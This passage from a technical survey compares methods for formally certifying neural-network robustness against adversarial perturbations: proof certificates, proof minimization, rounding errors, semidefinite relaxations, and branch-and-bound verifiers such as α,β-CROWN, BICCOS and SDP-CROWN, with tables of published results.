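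Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou found that no attack existed for 113 of them, and the certificates for those 113 contained more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 each on average. Recording the certificates slowed the search by 5.7% on average, but the researchers had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening limits. The certificates also don't cover the preprocessing that Marabou does before the search, so they would not reveal a mistake at that stage.

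### Making proofs smaller

Most of what a verifier records is unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) start from the contradiction at each leaf, trace the lemmas it uses, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest.

The algorithm can also shorten a proof by removing lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. Suppose the sum at a leaf is −2, and any negative sum gives a contradiction. If one lemma lowered the sum by 1, removing it leaves −1, which is still negative. The algorithm removes the lemmas that contribute least, as long as the sum stays below zero.

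The table shows averages over questions that every version of the method solved. "Lists" counts the lists of multipliers for leaves and lemmas together.

| Networks | Neurons | Lists before | Lists after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| Control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
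| Sentences | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The reductions are large, and the search took at most 24% longer. Memory mattered even more than checking time. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of completed proofs that no attack exists from 82 to 107, although 29 questions now timed out. On handwritten digits, checking a proof had taken an average of 1,633 seconds, compared with 1,278 seconds to find it.

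Even after minimization, the proofs are long for such small networks. The robot controllers have only 32 hidden neurons, but their proofs still contain about 8,000 lists. A purely linear proof for an ACAS Xu network would need at most about 600 lists for the limits on its 300 neurons, plus one or a few for the final bound, which is roughly a ninetieth of the minimized average. This comparison is not entirely fair, because Marabou splits only when its linear reasoning has failed, so many of these questions have no such short proof. When a relaxation does succeed, however, the proof is much shorter.

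Another approach is to verify a smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) merge neurons with similar output ranges and replace their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. The certificate combines a proof that the smaller network is safe with a proof that its possible outputs include all those of the original.

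In the two-neuron network, a verifier could remove b and let the output be a plus any number between 0 and 2, which makes the largest output 4. For t = 5, this gives a proof with a single neuron and no splits. For t = 3, it produces a spurious attack, and the verifier has to put b back. Elboher and colleagues expect this method to give smaller proofs, but they present it as work in progress and report no measured sizes. The saving will depend on how many neurons a verifier can merge before spurious attacks appear.

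*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a limit on the number of inequalities needed to certify a single leaf. If a set of linear inequalities in d variables has no solution, some certificate uses at most d + 1 of them, however many the verifier has generated. The small network has four variables, so five inequalities are always enough, and the linear proof for t = 3.5 used four. The theorem does not limit the number of leaves, which is what grows exponentially. Gokavarapu illustrates the method only with small examples. In one, two activations are each at most 1/8 but must add up to at least 1/3, and multipliers of 1 give a contradiction with a margin of 1/12.

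### Rounding errors

A verifier that uses ordinary computer arithmetic can be unsound even if its method is correct. Suppose part of a network computes

> ReLU(x + 1,000,000,000) − 1,000,000,000

for x between 0 and 1. The exact answer is x, so it can be as large as 1. But the common 32-bit format stores numbers near one billion only in steps of 64. The computer rounds the first sum back to one billion, and the result is 0 for every x. A verifier that calculates in this way would report a maximum of 0. If the network then runs on a machine with more precise arithmetic, an attacker can reach 1.

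Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a verifier performs millions of operations, and small errors can build up. Isac and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such errors, and cite Jia and Rinard, who have done so with verified networks.

The ACAS Xu certificates show how often rounding causes trouble in practice. In the 2022 experiment, 77 of the 1.46 million leaves failed the check, or about 1 in 19,000. A single bad leaf leaves a gap in the whole proof, and 16 of the 113 certificates had at least one. Isac and colleagues passed each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver that calculates more reliably, and it proved within 20 seconds per leaf that none contained an attack. Marabou's conclusions were therefore correct despite the errors in some of its proofs.

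This suggests using a fast verifier on the whole network and an SMT solver only to repair the few leaves where the verifier went wrong, since SMT solvers are far too slow to verify whole networks.

Anyone who relies on a certificate must still trust the checker. Gokavarapu's checkers use exact fractions and perform only sign tests, multiplications and comparisons, and he proves that they accept no false certificate. That proof covers the algorithm but not the code that implements it. Desmartin and colleagues go further by writing their checker for neural network proofs in Imandra, a system for both writing programs and proving them correct.

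### Making certificates exact

Linear certificates are the easiest to make exact. Every number that a computer stores is a fraction, so a checker can take the solver's rounded multipliers and redo the sum without rounding. The variables may then fail to cancel completely, but their known limits bound what is left over. At t = 3.5, the linear certificate for the small network gave each of four inequalities a multiplier of 1, and their sum was −0.5. Suppose the solver had returned 0.99 for the inequality that limits a. The leftover terms are

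> 0.01·a − 0.005·x1 − 0.005·x2 − 0.01.

Since a is at most 2 and neither input is below −1, these terms add up to at most 0.02, so the sum is at most −0.48, which is still a contradiction. Rounding can invalidate a linear proof only when the margin is extremely small. One then has to compute the multipliers as exact fractions, which can have very many digits.

Sum-of-squares certificates need more care, because the checker must also confirm that a matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The best degree-2 bound for the small network was 1 + √2, about 2.4142, and its multipliers contained √2, which no fraction equals. A slightly weaker bound has an exact certificate with simple fractions. With s = a + b and r = a − b as before,

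> 29/12 − s = (5/6)(1 − x1²) + (1/3)(1 − x2²)
>
> − (2/3)[a² − a(x1 + x2)] − (2/3)[b² − b(x1 − x2)]
>
> + (1/3)(r − x2)² + (5/6)(x1 − (2/5)s)² + (1/5)(s − 5/2)².

This proves a bound of about 2.4167. Giving up 0.0025 was enough to remove every square root.

On a large network, the solver's matrix usually has a few slightly negative eigenvalues. A standard remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry and raise the bound to compensate. With 10,000 activations scaled to between −1 and 1, adding one millionth to each entry raises the bound by about 0.01. That is acceptable if the network is robust by a wide margin.

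The checker still has to prove that the corrected matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The direct method is to factorize the matrix, which takes more than 300 billion operations for 10,000 rows, on fractions that gain digits as the factorization proceeds. Dathathri and colleagues use a full eigendecomposition for their final bound, which guards against a poor estimate of the largest eigenvalue but still has rounding error. A rigorous check would also need a proven limit on that error. A sum-of-squares certificate may be a single identity, but checking it exactly can take far more work than checking a linear certificate.

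Case-splitting certificates lie in between. The splits involve no rounding, because both cases include the point where the neuron's input is exactly zero, so no value falls between them. Each leaf is a linear certificate that can be checked as above. The difficulty is the number of leaves, since every one must pass.

Even an exact certificate applies only to an idealized network that computes without rounding. To cover the deployed network, a proof must also bound its rounding errors, and the network must be robust by a margin larger than that bound.

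## Which method verifies more: tighter relaxations or more cases

When a verifier splits a problem into cases, its running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases, but each one takes longer.

The two-neuron network shows what tightness can save. Without any splitting, the triangle relaxation bounds the output by 3 and the degree-2 semidefinite relaxation bounds it by 1 + √2, about 2.41. Now split on the neuron a. If a is off, both relaxations give 2. If a is on, the triangle still gives 3, but degree 2 gives 4/√3, about 2.31. With a = x1 + x2 and λ = √3/2, the proof is

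> 4/√3 − a − b = λ(1 − x1²) + (λ/3)(1 − x2²) − λ[b² − b(x1 − x2)]
>
> + λ(x1 − b/2 − 1/√3)² + (λ/3)(x2 + 3b/2 − √3)².

The number of cases therefore depends on the threshold t:

| Threshold | Cases with the triangle | Cases with degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.42 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.31 to 2.41 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.01 to 2.30 | 3 | 3 |

At t = 2.5, degree 2 is faster only if one semidefinite program takes less time than three linear programs. At t = 2.2, it saves nothing. On a large network, a tighter relaxation might save millions of cases or hardly any, and the only way to find out is by experiment.

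### The convex barrier experiment

The fast linear verifiers of the late 2010s lost accuracy because they used quick multipliers instead of the best ones, and took the same shortcut when computing the input ranges of the hidden neurons. Salman and colleagues tested how much these verifiers would improve if they kept the triangle relaxation but took no shortcuts. This required two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for the lower limit of its input and one for the upper, and then one for each wrong class. They solved about 100 million of these programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

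They also proved that Dvijotham and colleagues' method, which attaches multipliers to the network's exact equations without relaxing any neuron first, has the same best bound as the triangle relaxation.

The first experiment used classifiers of handwritten digits. The table covers three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the percentage of test images that the network misclassified with or without an attack. The other columns give the percentage that each verifier failed to prove robust, so lower is better.

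| Training and allowed change per pixel | Attack | Exact solver | Best linear relaxation | Quick linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacks, 0.1 | 15.86 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With linear bounds, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

On the network trained on attacks, solving every linear program exactly lowered the failure rate by about 10 percentage points but left it 46 points above the rate found by the attack. The exact solver, which used mixed-integer programming with a limit of one hour per image, closed more than half of that gap. It settled every image on the network trained with linear bounds.

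So there was already some evidence for splitting in 2019, although the paper was mainly about relaxations. The comparison does not give the methods equal computing time. In a later test on a laptop, the best linear relaxation took about 16 seconds per image on the network trained on attacks, far less than the hour allowed for the exact solver.

In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues measured the largest change each method could certify, using ten digit images and ten CIFAR-10 images on fully connected and convolutional networks of several sizes. For a network with nine layers of 500 neurons, trained on adversarial inputs, the quick bound certified changes of 0.021 per pixel on average and the best linear relaxation certified 0.029, but the attack succeeded only at 0.129. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, also trained on adversarial inputs, the figures were 0.024, 0.028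 and 0.038.

These gains are approximate because, to save time, the search for the best relaxation's distance stopped once it was within 5% of the quick bound's value. Many of the reported gains are only one or two such steps, but errors of that size could not hide an improvement large enough to close the gap.

The paper lists three sources of the remaining error. First, the relaxation treats the ranges of neurons in the same layer as independent. Second, loose ranges in early layers make the ranges in later layers looser. Third, every unstable neuron adds its own error. Semidefinite programs mainly address the first source, and case splitting addresses the third.

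### Low-rank semidefinite programs on the same networks

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) applied a faster way of solving the degree-2 relaxation to three of these networks. An ordinary semidefinite program for such a network uses a 985-by-985 matrix, which has about 970,000 entries. One row is for the constant 1, 784 are for the pixels and 200 are for the neurons.

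Chiu and Zhang's method replaces the matrix with a short vector for each row. The problem is the exact search for an attack when each vector has one coordinate, and the full semidefinite relaxation when each has as many coordinates as there are rows. In the two-neuron network, the spurious attack was an average of two cases, so two coordinates were enough to represent it. On the digit networks, they never needed more than ten coordinates per vector, for a total of fewer than 10,000 numbers.

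The shortened problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a relaxed attack that is only the best in its neighbourhood, and the value of that attack is not a valid bound. But the solver also returns multipliers, and any multipliers give a valid bound after a correction that uses the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. If the correction is large, the method adds a coordinate to the relaxed attack, uses the corresponding eigenvector to improve it, and runs the solver again. The multipliers are those of the full semidefinite program, so the method can't certify more than that program would, but it needs less computation.

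The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images each method verified, with average seconds per image in brackets. Branch and bound is α,β-CROWN, which runs bound propagation and case splitting on a GPU, with a time limit of 300 seconds. The low-rank program also used hidden-layer ranges from the best linear relaxation. "Euclidean" means that the limit is on the length of the whole change to the image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

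| Training and allowed change | Attack failed | Low-rank SDP | Branch and bound | Best linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks, Euclidean, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47) | 672 (24) | 209 (8) |
| On attacks, Euclidean, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56) | 248 (138) | 11 (11) |
| Normal, Euclidean, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156) | 124 (253) | 37 (19) |
| On attacks, per pixel, 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87) | 791 (2) | 314 (16) |
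| On attacks, per pixel, 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127) | 535 (22) | 11 (15) |
| Normal, per pixel, 0.05 | 401 | 267 (229) | 238 (43) | 10 (5) |
| With linear bounds, per pixel, 0.10 | 868 | 855 (125) | 818 (0.2) | 829 (13) |

For Euclidean changes, the tight relaxation clearly did better. At a length of 1.5, it verified 163 more images than branch and bound in less than half the time. For changes limited per pixel, the results were mixed. On the network trained on attacks, branch and bound verified at least as many images and was reportedly several times faster. Chiu and Zhang's own per-pixel results, in an appendix, don't support their broad claim that methods based on linear relaxations cannot significantly close the gap in reasonable time, even with case splitting.

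The last row is also a reason to be cautious about the times. Branch and bound verified 818 images in an average of 0.2 seconds, fewer images than the linear relaxation, which is odd for a complete method. The low-rank program verified 855, so branch and bound left at least 37 robust images unproved. If it had run for the full 300 seconds on each of those, those runs alone would have raised the average over 1,000 images to 11 seconds. Either the search stopped early or the average leaves out unfinished runs. An exact solver had settled every image on this network in the 2019 experiment, so the count of 818 understates what case splitting can do.

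The semidefinite approach works less well on deeper networks. Chiu and Zhang also tested digit-recognition networks with four, six and nine layers of 100 neurons each. Without ranges for the hidden layers, the low-rank program became loose at six layers, and at nine it was looser than the best linear relaxation for input changes measured by Euclidean distance. With those ranges it remained clearly tighter, but computing them still meant solving thousands of linear programs beforehand.

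### Why the shape of the threat model matters

A limit on each pixel makes the threat model a box, which suits a linear relaxation because the relaxation also assigns each neuron its own range. A limit on Euclidean length makes the threat model a ball, where a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Separate ranges can't represent this tradeoff. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box that contains a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

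Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, correct for this inside bound propagation. The two-neuron network shows how. Suppose that the attacker may choose any input within Euclidean distance 1 of the origin. The largest output is still 2, at (1, 0). Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the output is

> a + b = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

Taken separately, |z1| and |z2| can each reach √2, so the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1 + √2. But z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²), which is at most 2, so |z1| + |z2| is also at most 2. The output is therefore at most x1 + 1, which gives a bound of 2, the exact answer.

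SDP-CROWN applies the same idea to whole layers. It keeps the slopes that bound propagation finds and replaces the constant term with one that holds on the ball. Chiu and colleagues derived a formula for this constant from a semidefinite program, so the verifier doesn't have to solve one. The formula adds one adjustable number per layer, whereas an ordinary semidefinite relaxation adds about n² for a layer of n neurons. For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, they proved that the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes and can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the old one. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental.

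The tests covered nine networks, using the first 200 test images of each dataset and one GPU. The table gives verified accuracy as a percentage for five of the networks, with average seconds per image in brackets. The size of every allowed change to an image is measured as a Euclidean length. α-CROWN is bound propagation with adjustable slopes, β-CROWN adds case splitting, and BICCOS also adds cutting planes. The last column uses only the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

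| Network and allowed change | Correct under attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 (1.2) | 36 (302) | 38 (198) | 32.5 (2.5) | 29 |
| Digits, large convolutional, 0.3 | 84 | 0 (66) | 0 (307) | 0 (304) | 79.5 (88) | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 (5.8) | 35.5 (63) | 36 (101) | 42.5 (10) | 36.5 |
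| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional, 24/255 | 50.5 | 22.5 (9.2) | 30.5 (133) | 31.5 (133) | 46 (25) | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 (47) | 5 (289) | 6 (282) | 63.5 (73) | 47.5 |

The network in the last row has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Plain bound propagation verified 5 of the 200 images, and nearly five minutes of case splitting per image raised this to 10. SDP-CROWN verified 127 without splitting. Fixing one neuron as on or off removes only that neuron's error, so five minutes of splitting can barely tighten a bound when thousands of neurons contribute to its looseness.

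The small network in the first row is the exception. Splitting raised its verified share from 1.5% to 36%, more than SDP-CROWN's 32.5%, although it took over 100 times as long. GCP-CROWN, which takes its cutting planes from a general-purpose solver, reached 41%. The low-rank semidefinite program of 2023 verified the most, 53% against a ceiling of 54%, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the eight other networks.

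Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz bound, because otherwise there would have been little Euclidean robustness to verify. On eight of the nine networks, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes about a second or less in total, verified more images than any of the case-splitting methods. The retraining makes these networks unusual, so the size of SDP-CROWN's lead may not carry over to networks trained in other ways. But the experimenters probably didn't neglect the competing methods, since Huan Zhang, a co-author, also helped develop BICCOS.

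### Turning settled cases into constraints

Reusing settled cases can also make splitting more efficient. Ordinary branch and bound discards each case after proving it safe, without using the result on the remaining cases. BICCOS, the method Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns each settled case into a linear inequality that tightens the relaxation for the other cases.

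Recall the switch s, which is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Suppose that a case with neurons 1 and 3 both off contains no attack. Any attack must then have at least one of them on, so

> s1 + s3 ≥ 1.

In general, if a settled case fixes some neurons on and others off, the new inequality requires

> (sum of the switches fixed on) − (sum of the switches fixed off) ≤ (number fixed on) − 1.

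This is the same information that a conflict clause records in a SAT solver. Written as an inequality, it also constrains fractional switches, so it can improve the bound in cases where the verifier has not yet split on either neuron.

In the two-neuron network with t = 3, the case with a off has a bound of 2, so any attack must have a on, and its switch must be 1. Splitting on b instead shows that b's switch must also be 1. Adding both constraints to the original relaxation forces a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. The output is then 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the proof is complete without splitting on both neurons together. Before its main search, BICCOS similarly grows many shallow trees with different splits and collects inequalities from all of them.

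Unlike the cutting planes described earlier, these inequalities exclude real inputs, such as (−1, 0), which turns a off. This is safe because the verifier has already proved that none of the excluded inputs is an attack. But a certificate would also have to contain that proof, since a checker could not confirm the inequality from the network alone.

An inequality that involves k neurons excludes only one in 2^k of their on/off patterns, so one with many neurons rules out very little. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from each case it has proved safe, using a score for how much each neuron contributed. If the case is still provably safe without the constraint on a neuron, BICCOS removes that neuron from the inequality, which then excludes twice as many patterns.

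Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful inequalities during a search and verifies more instances than other leading tools on a wide range of benchmarks, including large networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On networks of that size, GCP-CROWN gains little because the general-purpose solver that supplies its cuts may return none before time runs out. In the Euclidean tests above, however, BICCOS was never more than 2 percentage points ahead of β-CROWN. Making better use of settled cases helped little there because few cases could be settled.

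BICCOS is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The competition runs verifiers on shared benchmarks. These wins are good evidence that fast linear bounds combined with case splitting are the best general-purpose choice, and Chiu and colleagues note that many of the highly ranked tools rely on bound propagation. But the wins don't show how much each component contributes, because α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation, splitting and cuts. They also provide little evidence about Euclidean changes, where the same tool did badly on large networks.

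### Choosing where to split

The number of cases also depends on which splits the verifier chooses. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied this choice for linear and semidefinite relaxations in *Partition-based convex relaxations for certifying the robustness of ReLU neural networks*. They split the set of allowed inputs and relaxed each part separately. For a network with one hidden layer, splitting the set along every boundary where a neuron switches on or off removes all the error of the linear relaxation but can create exponentially many parts.

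A verifier can make only a few of these cuts, and finding the ones that reduce the error most is NP-hard. An alternative is a quickly computed formula that picks the cut with the smallest worst-case error. Semidefinite relaxations make different errors, so they need a different rule. A semidefinite relaxation may therefore look weaker than it is when a comparison puts it into a search designed for linear ones.

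### How the methods compare

In the table, d is the degree of a sum-of-squares proof and n is the number of neurons, except in the last row, where n is the number of unstable neurons.

| Method | What it adds to the set of attacks | Computation | Threat models it suits | Scale reached | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | Activations that are slightly wrong, neuron by neuron | A backward pass for each bound | Limits on each pixel | 65,000 neurons in under a minute per image | Errors add up unless training has kept them small |
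| Semidefinite relaxation (degree 2) | Averages in which errors cancel | About n³ for low-rank solvers, up to n⁶ for standard ones | Euclidean limits | About 20,000 activations, with up to 3 GPU hours per image | Loosens with depth and needs good ranges for hidden layers |
| Higher-degree sum-of-squares | Fewer such averages as the degree rises | Matrices with about n^(d/2) rows | Any set that polynomials describe | Eight layers of eight neurons | Becomes too large to solve |
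| Exact case splitting | Nothing, once it has settled every case | Up to 2^n cases | Small changes that leave few neurons unstable | Competition networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | Runs out of time |

SDP-CROWN falls between the first two rows of the table. It takes a little longer than bound propagation but recovers much of the tightness that a semidefinite program achieves over a ball of inputs. The table omits the largest certified networks, those of LipNeXt, because certifying an image with them requires no search.

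The "scale reached" column shows how large a network each method has run on, not how much it proved. The linear entry comes from the network on which α-CROWN verified only 2.5% of the images. The semidefinite entry comes from a network on which nearly half the images that survived an attack remained undecided.

The experiments differ in other ways that affect the ranking. Salman and colleagues used a CPU cluster, Chiu and Zhang used a laptop, and Chiu and colleagues used a data-centre GPU, which particularly helps bound propagation. Some results count all test images, while others count only those the network classifies correctly. Some networks were trained normally and others on adversarial inputs, with linear bounds or to have a small Lipschitz constant, and each kind of training favours some verifiers over others.

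The evidence favors different methods for the two kinds of threat model. When the perturbation limit applies to each pixel, a fast linear bound with case splitting usually verifies about as much as a semidefinite program in much less time. When the limit is on Euclidean distance and the network is large, tightening the relaxation first verifies far more, because the initial bound is too loose for splitting to tighten enough.

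A fair test would run several relaxations inside the same branch-and-bound program: the triangle, the stronger inequalities for single neurons, SDP-CROWN's bound and a low-rank semidefinite program. Each would use the splitting rule that suits it best. The test would use the same images and hardware throughout, both kinds of limit, and networks trained in all four ways. On the smaller networks, an exact solver could run for days to establish which images are robust, so that a missed attack would not be counted as a failed proof.

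The most informative result would be a curve for each relaxation showing the share of images settled after one second, one minute and one hour. If the linear relaxation settled fewer images at first but overtook the semidefinite one within the hour, that would favour checking more cases. If it stayed behind throughout, the time would be better spent on a tighter relaxation.
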